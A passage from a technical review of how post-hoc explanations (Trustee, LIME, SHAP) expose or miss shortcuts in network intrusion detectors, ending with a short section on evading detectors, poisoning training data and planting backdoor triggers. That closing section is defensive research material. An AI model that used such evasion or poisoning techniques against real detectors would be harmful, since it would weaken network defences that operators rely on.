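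The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times without it, most trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others only about 80% of the time. Step 5 is more debatable because it treats small branches as overfitting that a reader can ignore, and a rare attack may well fall on one. Users can ask for more branches, but a new run will usually produce a somewhat different tree.

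Trustee presents the result in a trust report, which shows the pruned tree with the number of samples on each branch. The report also shows how accuracy changes after removing the most important features and retraining the model. If accuracy barely changes, many features probably carry the same accidental information. The report also plots the values of the important features for each class, so an expert can compare them with real traffic. The expert still has to make the diagnosis, because a tree that needs only two or three features may indicate a shortcut, or it may mean that the problem was easy and never needed machine learning.

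### What the trees showed

One of the models was a neural network for detecting VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel. It took the first 784 bytes of each session as input, and its published precision and recall were at least 99.9%. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a tree with just three decision nodes that reproduced all of the network's outputs on the test data.

The tree tested bytes 49, 43 and 47, which have nothing to do with VPN use. The ordinary traffic files all contained an Ethernet header, the part of a packet that carries hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN samples lacked one, so the fields that followed appeared at different byte positions. In most VPN samples, byte 49 was the protocol number, 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. In ordinary samples, it was part of the sending machine's hardware address. The tree's first rule checked whether this byte was 17 or less.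 The tree needed more than one rule because two of the machines that produced ordinary traffic also had a low number in that position.

Another model was meant to recognise Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. The model was a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, trained on 78 flow features from CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset with 13 kinds of attack. It detected Heartbleed with an F1 of 1.0, but the test data contained as few as three Heartbleed flows. Trustee's full tree had 899 nodes, and the first rule in the pruned version identified Heartbleed by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. After Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total waiting time between the server's packets separated the attack almost as well. They checked the recorded packets and found that the attacker had never closed the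 connection between requests, which inflated the total.

They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection once the server had leaked its data. The random forest missed all of them, so its F1 score fell to 0.

The third model, nPrintML, takes packet headers bit by bit, with 4,480 features for the first five packets of a flow. It scored 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. Its tree relied on the time-to-live (TTL) field, a counter that the sender sets and each router lowers by one. In this dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. Most attacks also came from a machine whose operating system starts the counter at 64, while the machine behind the distributed denial-of-service attacks started it at 128. The model could therefore sort the traffic by where it came from and which operating system sent it.

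Jacobs and colleagues tested nPrintML on about 4,000 flows from a university network, which they labelled using alerts from Suricata. Its average F1 was 0.282, and it missed all 1,344 denial-of-service flows. Some labels may be wrong because Suricata makes mistakes, but that could hardly explain why the model missed every one of these flows. Its F1 on port scans was only 0.13. It had learned to recognise scans by the lack of a second packet, but most scans on the university network had one.

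Trustee found something similar in Kitsune, the anomaly detector that DeepAID explains. Kitsune's scores for a Mirai botnet attack depended mainly on packet volume. When the researchers spaced out the attack's scanning packets, the scores fell into the range of normal traffic. They don't claim that Kitsune fails on other attacks.

### A perfect match can still miss the cause

The VPN tree matched the neural network on every test sample, but it didn't fully describe how the network worked. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by altering the three bytes in the VPN samples to look like those of ordinary traffic. If the network had followed the tree's logic, it would have misclassified every VPN sample, but its score didn't change.

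| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The missing Ethernet header had shifted all the later bytes, so dozens of them differed between VPN and ordinary traffic. The tree needed only three of these bytes, while the network could use others instead. Many rules would have produced the same outputs on this dataset, and fidelity can't distinguish between them because it only counts matching outputs. The tree had perfect fidelity but poor faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output.

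The Heartbleed experiment supports the same conclusion, although Jacobs and colleagues don't draw attention to it. The new attacks had about the same maximum packet size as the old ones, so the tree's first rule should have caught them. The random forest caught none, so it must have relied on more than that rule.

The VPN tree was still useful. It led the researchers to the misaligned headers, and from there they worked out which larger blocks of bytes to alter. It showed the right kind of fault but not all the bytes involved, which they learned only by changing the input and rerunning the model.

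These tests can also mislead. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set the IP addresses to zero in the test data of two traffic classifiers, YaTC and NetMamba. Both classifiers' F1 scores fell by 11 to 13 points. But when the researchers zeroed the addresses in the training data too, the scores returned to about 99%. Much of the original loss apparently came from testing the models on unfamiliar input. The VPN detector's fall to 0.398 may be partly due to the same effect. The unchanged score after altering three bytes is more reliable, since unfamiliar input would normally lower a score.

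Retraining a model without a field can't establish whether the original model used that field either. It only shows whether a model could do without it. The retrained model may also learn another shortcut. Jacobs and colleagues kept removing prominent features from nPrintML's data and retraining it until only the bits of the TCP options remained. The model still scored 0.990, and the trees showed that it was still separating the classes by single bits.

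### The trouble with the datasets

Two of these models learned from CIC-IDS-2017, which has many problems besides its TTL values. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling errors in both this dataset and its 2018 successor. Many of these problems come from CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the packets into flow features. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) adds that the program's developers misunderstood parts of TCP, and that one of the denial-of-service attacks was implemented incorrectly.

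Other researchers have since repaired the program and released corrected versions of the data. But *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) still describes CIC-IDS-2017 as one of the most used benchmarks for intrusion detection. That study started from the corrected release and removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which left 1.4 million benign flows but only 11 Heartbleed flows, so it excluded the attack from its experiments. With so few examples, a perfect Heartbleed score on this dataset means very little, whatever the explanation looks like.

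An explanation can't repair a dataset like this, and it may not expose every fault. If the labels are wrong, a model may reproduce them using sensible features, and a reader who checks only whether the features look reasonable would approve the model.

### Using explanations to collect better data

*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used Trustee to decide what data to collect next. The netUnicorn platform runs scripted traffic on many machines and records it, so researchers can change an experiment and repeat it quickly. The team trained four models to detect brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one password after another on a web service. They trained the models on traffic from a campus network and tested them in a network spread over several cloud providers.

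| Round | First feature in the tree | F1 on campus data | F1 in the cloud network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTL | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| 1 | TCP window size | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| 2 | Average segment size | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

In the first dataset, nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic had the same TTL because of how the campus network was laid out. The researchers used a more varied mix of machines for the next round. The models then relied instead on the TCP window size, the amount of data a machine is ready to receive. It can reflect strain on a server but should be only weakly related to attacks. For the last round, the researchers made the attack tool open a new connection for each password and added more, and more varied, harmless traffic. The top features could then plausibly distinguish repetitive login attempts from normal use.

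Campus scores fell as cloud scores rose, as one would expect if the early models had been relying on quirks of the campus network. LIME and SHAP also picked out the shortcuts, as Trustee had. For the first dataset, they ranked TTL highest in all 100 samples that the researchers examined. However, Beltiukov and colleagues argue that local explanations alone couldn't establish that the model as a whole relied on the shortcut.

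It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the explanations. Doubling the data without changing how it was collected never brought the cloud score above 0.82. For the two neural networks, deleting the suspect feature from the second dataset worked nearly as well as collecting new data, but the two tree-based models reached only 0.58 and 0.63 with the feature deleted. These comparisons support the approach, but the experiment had no group that collected equally varied data without seeing any explanations, and the last round changed several things at once. The explanations clearly showed the researchers what to fix, though a careful team might have thought of the same changes without them.

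### Why finding nothing proves nothing

An auditor can prove that a model is faulty with one example, such as a Heartbleed detector that misses 1,000 realistic Heartbleed attacks. Proving that a model has no shortcuts would require ruling out every possible one, including combinations of features that no pruned tree shows. Jacobs and colleagues say that the absence of visible problems doesn't make a model trustworthy.

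After the last round, Trustee, LIME and SHAP showed no obvious shortcut in the netUnicorn models. But when Beltiukov and colleagues repeated the attack with a different password-guessing tool, the average F1 fell to about 0.84. Training on both tools brought it back to 0.93. The explanations had not shown that the models were partly tuned to one tool.

In the successful cases, the auditors also had a good idea of what to look for, since people who work with networks know to check TTL and source ports. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without such prior knowledge. They planted shortcuts in the training data of image models, for example by putting a hospital tag on every hand X-ray from one age group. They classed a model as defective if adding the tag to other images switched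 its answer to that age group more than 85% of the time. They then compared explanations of defective and sound models.

Feature attributions highlighted the tag when someone who knew about it examined images that contained it. On images without the tag, the explanations did not clearly show that the model was defective. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. The attributions also produced false alarms, often highlighting the tag on tagged X-rays even though a sound model ignored it. The similarity of these attributions to a map showing only the tag was 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag.

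Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a defective model was 4. Among participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them hesitate but not reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those using a method that tests for a concept named in advance gave a median of 2.

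*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare explanations of sound and defective models, and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. However, a measurable difference between the two sets of explanations is not enough for an auditor, who usually has only one model and no sound copy to compare it with.

Results from images may not apply to networks, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge. Flow features have names, so an expert may notice "TTL" at the top of a list even if nobody suspected it. That advantage largely disappears with models that take raw bytes, because somebody has to work out what byte 49 means. Access to the data also matters. Trustee's users generally examined the training data, which contained the shortcut. An outside auditor who can submit only their own traffic may be closer to the person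 looking at X-rays without tags.

### Have newer models learned better?

Many recent traffic classifiers are pretrained. They first learn general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled traffic, and developers then adapt them to a particular task with a smaller labelled dataset. Pretraining might make them less dependent on the quirks of any one dataset.

So far the audits are discouraging. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (2025), Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues examined nine models, including the pretrained ET-BERT and YaTC, from eight papers whose results they could reproduce. All nine had reported F1 scores close to 1, but none held up when examined with Trustee. The selection was informal, so the result doesn't mean that every published model is bad. The group, which includes some of Trustee's developers, also concedes that decision trees can't adequately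 imitate every complex model.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without using explanations. *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) randomised the fields that could identify a particular session or recording. ET-BERT's accuracy dropped by 0.32 to 0.59, and YaTC's by 0.25 to 0.68. *ProtoTab* (2026), citing two reassessments of this kind, puts the typical loss on modern encrypted traffic at more than 20 percentage points.

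Yu and colleagues changed how they split the data and kept the fields unchanged. In a random split, flows started by the same machine can end up in both the training and the test data, so a model may succeed by recognising the machine. The researchers instead put all of a machine's flows in either the training or the test data. On the public VPN dataset that the three-node tree came from, YaTC's F1 fell from 78.3% to 23.2%, and NetMamba's from 72.6% to 23.6%. The training data then covered fewer kinds of behaviour, which may explain some of the drop, but a model that had learned what the applications look like should have done better.

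Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that tools such as Trustee tie the diagnosis to one model and one method of explanation. Their own tool, BiasSeeker, looks for shortcuts in the dataset before anyone trains a model. It calculates how much each packet field $X$ reveals about the label $Y$, using adjusted mutual information:

$$\mathrm{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

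$I$ measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, and $H$ is the initial uncertainty. Subtracting the expected value $\mathbb{E}[I]$ removes the association that would arise by chance. A score near 1 means that the field almost determines the label, and an expert then decides whether it should. Across 19 datasets, addresses and ports were consistently among the highest-ranked fields. The TCP window size, netUnicorn's second shortcut, varied greatly with connection quality even when the applications were the same.

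This check is easy to run and works for any model, but it finds the shortcuts available in the data, which may not be the ones a particular model uses. Yu and colleagues found that a classifier using only the destination port lost 48 points of F1 on the VPN dataset once packets from the same connection could no longer appear in both training and test data, so the port had been an effective shortcut. Yet removing the port from a classifier that had all the fields, and retraining it, lowered F1 by only 0.1 points. Knowing about the port would help a designer choose a dataset, but an auditor investigating a deployed detector would still have to test that detector.

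A model can sometimes be right to rely on a field that looks suspicious. Wang and colleagues point out that the name of the server a device contacts is a reasonable clue to which application is running, but a fragile one for detecting malware, because malware writers can change it. They also accept that a model might make good use of addresses in a fixed industrial network, where the same machines keep the same ones. The same feature could be a shortcut on one network and sound evidence on another, so readers of an explanation need to know where the model will run.

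## How reliable are explanations computed after the decision?

Knowing the network helps a reader only if the explanation describes the model correctly. Post-hoc explanations can misdescribe the model even when nobody has tampered with the model, the data or the explanation software. Developers can fix some of these failures by changing the software, but others are inherent to attributions.

### Flows that cannot exist

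Attribution methods can give the detector inputs that break protocol rules, like the UDP flow with SYN flags in the earlier Shapley calculation. The detector still scores such a flow, but the score is more or less arbitrary because the training data contained no examples of one.

Suppose a second model gives this impossible flow a score of 0.60 instead of 0.20 and otherwise matches the first.

| | First model | Second model |
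|---|---|---|
| Score: UDP, no SYN flags | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score: TCP, no SYN flags | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score: TCP, many SYN flags | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score: UDP, many SYN flags (impossible) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Attribution to TCP | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Attribution to SYN flags | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the second model, TCP adds 0.30 and the SYN flags add 0.50, regardless of which is added first. This reverses the first model's ranking, although both models treat every flow that could occur on a real network the same way. An analyst would conclude that the first model relies mainly on the protocol and the second on the SYN flags.

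El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this problem domain blindness and give a condition that prevents it. They first write down rules that every valid flow must obey. For example, a duration can't be negative, the largest packet can't be smaller than the average one, and TCP-only flags must be zero in other protocols. They then prove that if two models return the same information for every valid flow, an explanation method that submits only valid flows produces the same explanation for both. In the proof, the method's first query is the same for both models, so it gets the same reply and sends the same next query, and so on to the end.

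For methods that choose their queries at random, the result becomes a bound:

$$\Pr\bigl[E(f,x)\neq E(g,x)\bigr]\le\min(\Lambda_f,\Lambda_g)$$

$E(f,x)$ is the explanation of model $f$ for flow $x$, and $\Lambda_f$ is the probability that a run on $f$ includes at least one invalid (impossible) flow. $E(g,x)$ and $\Lambda_g$ are the same quantities for a second model $g$, and both runs use the same random numbers. El-Mahmoud and colleagues haven't measured $\Lambda$ for any method, so it isn't known how often standard tools submit invalid flows.

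Two models could give every valid flow the same score and still get different explanations from methods that use gradients. For example, the gradient for the SYN count of a UDP flow measures how the score would change if SYN flags appeared, which can't happen in UDP. The scores on valid flows therefore don't determine this gradient, and it can differ between the two models.

The theorem guarantees consistent explanations but not correct ones, so someone still has to decide how to divide the credit between features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues propose resetting TCP-only fields in UDP flows, which gives 0.55 for TCP and 0.25 for the SYN flags in both models. But a flow has to use TCP before it can carry SYN flags, so one could argue that only the order with TCP first makes sense. Using that order alone also involves only possible flows and treats the two models alike, but it gives 0.30 for TCP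 and 0.50 for the SYN flags.

A flow can also obey all the written rules and still be unrealistic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish flows that pass their checks from flows that resemble real data and flows that could be reconstructed as actual packets. Their experiments enforce only the checks, and only partially. The repair covers LIME and Kernel SHAP, but the versions of SHAP that use a model's internal structure receive only a different set of background flows.

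### Does the same flow get the same explanation twice?

LIME alters the flow at random, so two runs on the same flow can produce different explanations. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of five features score 0.67 if they share four and 0.43 if they share three. The researchers tested LIME on three kinds of model (a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost) and four datasets. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

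| Dataset | Standard LIME | Protocol-aware LIME |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Standard LIME looked perfectly repeatable in six of the twelve cases. When the researchers kept its altered copies closer to valid traffic, average repeatability in those six fell to 0.575. An operator who had checked only standard LIME's repeatability would have trusted it far too much. In the other six cases, the same change raised average repeatability from 0.31 to 0.58. This protocol-aware version was moderately repeatable in all twelve cases, while standard LIME ranged from perfect to very poor. On NSL-KDD, two standard runs on the same flow would typically share only one or two features out of five.

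The experiment can't show that impossible flows caused the difference, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repair together. Protocol-aware LIME picks a new protocol for each copy, so a copy of a TCP flow may become a UDP flow. It also draws the other categorical features from all training flows that use the chosen protocol. These more varied copies might lower repeatability even without the repair. The researchers leave separate tests of the two changes to future work.

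SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored 1.0 in every case because they performed a fixed calculation in these experiments. This helps an auditor reproduce an old explanation, but the explanation can be wrong in the same way every time.

Operators may also want similar flows to get similar explanations. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) tested this on CICIoT2023, a dataset of attacks on smart devices, by altering flows slightly without changing the predicted class and comparing SHAP's attributions before and after. Attributions were most stable for a random forest, while the top-ranked features changed more often for XGBoost. But explaining 5,000 flows took 701 seconds for the random forest, over 400 times as long as the 1.5 seconds for XGBoost.

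### Marking explanations without an answer key

Researchers can check a detector's alerts against labelled attacks, but they usually can't check its explanations this way because no dataset records the true reasons for a model's outputs. They therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, each of which can mislead.

The most common test of an explanation is to remove the features it ranks highly and see whether the model's score falls. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced these features with their average values, then calculated the correlation between the attributions and the falls in the score. A correlation of 1 means that larger attributions went with proportionally larger falls, and a negative correlation means that larger attributions tended to go with smaller falls.

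LIME's correlation changed sign in five of the twelve cases when the researchers switched to the protocol-aware version. For the neural network, it went from 0.49 to −0.30 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and from −0.05 to 0.20 on NSL-KDD. The switch also changed which methods looked best. On average, Integrated Gradients scored higher than DeepLIFT for the neural network in the standard versions (0.57 to 0.51) but lower in the protocol-aware ones (0.43 to 0.54).

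These figures don't establish that protocol-aware LIME is less faithful, because the test can submit impossible flows. If 80% of flows use TCP, the "average" protocol is 80% TCP, which no real flow can have. The average maximum packet size may also be smaller than the smallest packet in the flow being tested. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that their theorem extends to such tests, so an invalid query can change a faithfulness score as well as an explanation.

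The SYN example shows how badly this test can fail. In the first model, changing TCP to UDP lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, and removing the SYN flags lowers it to 0.40, so the test confirms that TCP matters more. In the second model, changing TCP to UDP lowers the score only to 0.60, so the test confirms that the SYN flags matter more. Both explanations pass because the same arbitrary score determines both the ranking and the test result.

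Retraining the model without a feature avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different model. Tolay's XGBoost detector relied heavily on a feature called Number, according to the model's built-in measure of importance. The feature's median was 10 for harmless traffic and 100 for attacks. Such round values might come from how the dataset was built, though Tolay leaves this open. Removing Number and retraining lowered F1 from 0.985597 to 0.985574. The new model performed almost as well using the other features, so the test couldn't show whether the importance measure was right about the original.

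A third test compares explanations with what experts expect. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, El-Mahmoud and colleagues listed six to eight features that ought to matter for each type of attack, and counted how many appeared among an explanation's top 15. The best method varied by attack type and found between 40% and 63% of the expected features. This test assumes that the model has learned sensible criteria, so a faithful explanation of the VPN detector, which relied on misaligned headers, would have failed it.

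Researchers can plant a known reason in a model, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags on X-rays, and check whether the explanations identify it. This is a much better test, but a method that finds a planted shortcut may still miss what an ordinary detector has learned.

### When two methods disagree

Explanations can share few important features, so an operator who has no known correct explanation to check against may gain little by running several methods and trusting the features on which they agree. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of model-and-explanation-method combinations on each dataset. The average rank correlation between their feature lists was only 0.26 to 0.31. Their top five features had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.17 to 0.32, or roughly one to three shared features.

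Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different models may use different features. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed about the same neural network on NSL-KDD, with a rank correlation of −0.14. High agreement can be misleading too. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.97 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but both were applied to the same network and used the same rule for setting baselines. A poor baseline would therefore make both explanations less reliable.

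Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared Trustee with SHAP on detectors trained on a Mirai botnet dataset. For each detector, they took three paths through Trustee's tree, ran SHAP on flows that followed each path, and calculated the share of the path's features that were also among SHAP's top features. The average share was 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and zero for ENIDrift. They could not get SHAP to work on a fourth detector, HELAD.

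The Kitsune figure appears to be a mistake. Kumar and Thing give its three scores as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.367, almost the same as HorusEye's. HorusEye's score is also hard to interpret, because Trustee's tree described that detector very badly. These detectors output numerical scores, so fidelity here measures how closely the tree reproduces them:

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{\sum_j\bigl(f(x_j)-g(x_j)\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\bigl(f(x_j)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

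Here $f$ is the detector, $\bar f$ is its average score and $g$ is the tree. A perfect tree gets 1, and a tree that always predicts the average gets 0. HorusEye's tree got −1.365, so it did worse than always predicting the average. Yet Trustee listed the same ten features for HorusEye in all three runs. An operator who relied on repeatability and agreement with SHAP would have picked HorusEye as the best-explained detector of the group.

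For Kitsune, the full tree reached a fidelity of 0.786 but had 133,377 nodes. Pruning reduced it to 37 nodes and lowered its fidelity to 0.721. ENIDrift's tree had five nodes and a fidelity of 0.715, but ENIDrift turns packets into lists of 200 numbers with no individual meaning, so the tree's features are entries such as "f44". ENIDrift's explanations were also very unstable. On average, the ten features that SHAP ranked highest had little more than one in common between runs.

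Trustee and SHAP may produce different lists of important features without either being wrong. Trustee's decision tree needs only one of several features that carry the same information, whereas SHAP may divide the credit among them. The tree is also built to separate harmless from malicious traffic across the dataset, while SHAP measures which features moved particular scores away from the average. A reader who takes both lists to be "the features the model uses" will mistake these differences for a contradiction.

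*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports much better agreement between LIME and SHAP, which matched on the top three features in 91.4% of 500 access decisions in a cloud system. However, the same passage describes SHAP's tree explainer as incompatible with the model that made those decisions, so it is unclear what LIME's explanations were compared with.

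### Why correlated features have no stable ranking

Features of network traffic often rise and fall together, like the SYN error rates in NSL-KDD. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of such features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, a stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete ranking has no ties.

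The proof starts from two features that carry much the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another may produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

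When two features are interchangeable, which one a faithful ranking puts first is effectively random each time the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theory predicts this instability more accurately than it predicts how unevenly a model uses the two features. At a correlation of 0.9, it implies that boosted trees use one feature about 5.3 times as often as the other, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

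Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the attributions, and treat features as tied when the average can't separate them. This would help a designer who wants to know which kinds of information are useful for detecting attacks, but an auditor investigating why the bakery lost its connection needs a faithful explanation of the one model that made the decision. If the provider has since retrained the detector and kept no copy of the old version, an explanation computed from the new one may rank a different feature first for reasons unrelated to the bakery's traffic.

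### What an attribution can't tell anyone

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more fundamental limit, which applies even to a single model that nobody retrains. It concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete, in a different sense from Caraker and colleagues', if its attributions add up to the difference between the flow's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own contribution.

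A detector that uses only the packet count might give a score of 0.10 at a baseline of zero packets and 0.90 for a flow of 50 packets. A complete method must attribute the 0.80 difference to the packet count, whether the score is still rising at 50 packets, has levelled off or has begun to fall. A customer therefore can't tell from the attribution whether sending slightly fewer packets would lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged.

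Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to models with many features. Suppose somebody uses only the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near a flow, such as whether its score rises or falls as a feature increases. They measure that person's success by sensitivity and specificity, the guaranteed rates of correct answers when the model behaves in the one way and in the other. For complete and linear methods,

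$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gets 50% on both, and according to this formula no rule based on the attributions can guarantee better. The proof uses two models that behave differently near the flow but have the same attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves far from the flow, on the way to the baseline.

The theorem applies when the features vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and the type of model is flexible enough to include the awkward cases, as neural networks of reasonable size are. It also concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions revealed which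 way the score would move if a feature increased, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments.

None of the datasets contained network traffic, so the size of the problem for intrusion detectors is unknown. LIME, which isn't complete, and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The tabular results are mildly encouraging because network flow records are also tabular, but Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to know in advance when a method would work.

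They also identify what can still be learned despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all of these methods describe it correctly. If the question is about a tiny change to one feature, the gradient answers it. For larger changes, the person can submit altered inputs and look at the scores. About 20,000 queries give a 90% chance of detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, assuming a known limit on how fast the score can change. That is only four times as many as LIME used for one explanation in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, although the number grows exponentially with the number of features checked together. For network traffic, the tester also has to make sure the altered flows are possible, ideally by generating new packets, as Jacobs and colleagues did with their Heartbleed attacks.

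### Do the proposed repairs work?

One way to avoid impossible flows is to teach the explanation method which feature values occur together. Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026), in *HiFi-XAI*, do this by changing how a Shapley calculation fills in missing features. Instead of assuming that features vary independently, HiFi-XAI defines the value of a set of features $S$ as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

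This is the average score over flows that match the real flow on the features in $S$. The other features, $X_{\bar S}$, vary as they do in those flows, so if the calculation keeps a high SYN flag count, it should fill in TCP as the protocol. To estimate the average, the software fits a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to training flows similar to the one under investigation, then draws the missing values from that model.

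The published algorithm doesn't quite match this definition. It draws values from the mixture regardless of the features it has kept, so it can still combine values that don't belong together. A Gaussian mixture also produces continuous values, so it could return 11 for a protocol number that should be 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP, unless the software corrects it afterwards.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the method by removing the 10, 20 or 30 features it ranked highest and measuring how many more attacks the detector missed. They report that recall fell further than when they removed the features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest, for five types of detector and two datasets. They also compared their results with published systems. On CICIoT2023, removing 30 features lowered recall by 63 percentage points for their random forest, but by only one point for a random forest that other researchers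 had explained with SHAP. These were different detectors, so the gap may have little to do with the explanations. Removing 30 of 46 features is also a drastic change, and the test evaluates a ranking for the whole dataset, not the explanation of any one alert.

Even a perfect version of this method could credit features that the model does not use. Suppose a detector gives 0.90 to flows with many SYN flags and 0.10 to all others, regardless of protocol. Half the traffic uses UDP, and half of the TCP flows have many SYN flags, so the average score is 0.30. Among TCP flows alone it is 0.50, since only they can have SYN flags. Learning that a flow uses TCP therefore raises its expected score by 0.20, but adds nothing if the SYN flags are already known. For a flow with many SYN flags, the Shapley value averages these two effects and gives TCP 0.10, leaving 0.50 for the SYN flags. Ordinary SHAP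 would correctly give TCP no credit.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same problem, with irrelevant features receiving large attributions. An analyst who wants to know what was suspicious about a flow may not mind, since the protocol is a real clue. But a designer who wants to know whether the model uses a suspicious field could easily get the wrong answer. Impossible flows can distort the attributions from ordinary SHAP, while the conditional version can attribute a decision to features that the model never used.

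HiFi-XAI is also slow on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, one explanation took 125 seconds for CIC-IDS-2017 and 71 seconds for CICIoT2023. At that rate, the device could explain about 700 or 1,200 alerts a day, far fewer than the 3,000 that Fuchs reports for an enterprise. Awasthi and colleagues present its low memory use, under 17 MB while explaining, as the main achievement.

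Using an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, avoids the problem of faithfulness. The path a flow takes through a decision tree is exactly how the tree reached its decision, so nobody has to approximate it or submit impossible flows. Tolay's results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy much. On CICIoT2023, a single decision tree had an F1 of 0.9854, against 0.9856 for XGBoost. However, 95% of the test flows were attacks, which makes F1 insensitive to false alarms. The tree wrongly flagged 0.97% of harmless flows and XGBoost 0.46%, so the tree would raise about 5,100 more false alerts per million harmless flows.

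Tolay's tree could be up to 20 levels deep, so an analyst could follow one decision through at most 20 conditions but couldn't take in the whole tree at a glance. The nine-node tree that Nadeem and colleagues built for CTU-13 was easy to read but did badly once they removed its shortcuts. Reading a path also can't settle whether its conditions make sense. If Tolay's tree checks whether Number is closer to 10 or to 100, an analyst knows for certain that the tree used this check, but still has to find out whether it reflects the attack or how the attack was recorded.

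## Can explanations detect tampering with a model or its inputs?

An attacker who wants a network detector to fail can alter the traffic it inspects, poison its training data, or modify or replace the trained model. Each kind of tampering might leave a trace in the detector's explanations. Researchers have built tools that look for such traces, mostly in image classifiers.

### What tampering might leave behind

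An attacker can evade a detector without touching the model by changing features of a flow, such as packet sizes or timing, until its score falls below the alert threshold. The flow is still an attack, so many of its features may still look suspicious, and an explanation might show a few odd values outweighing them. But the flow raises no alert, so nobody would normally ask for an explanation. To find altered flows this way, an operator has to generate explanations for the traffic that the model classified as harmless, which is usually almost all of it.

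Poisoning happens before the model is finished. If every training example with a certain pattern has the label "harmless", the model may learn to let through anything that contains the pattern. This hidden rule is a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is the trigger. In an explanation, a trigger would look much like a shortcut the model learned by accident. It might appear only in explanations of inputs that contain it, as with the hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues planted.

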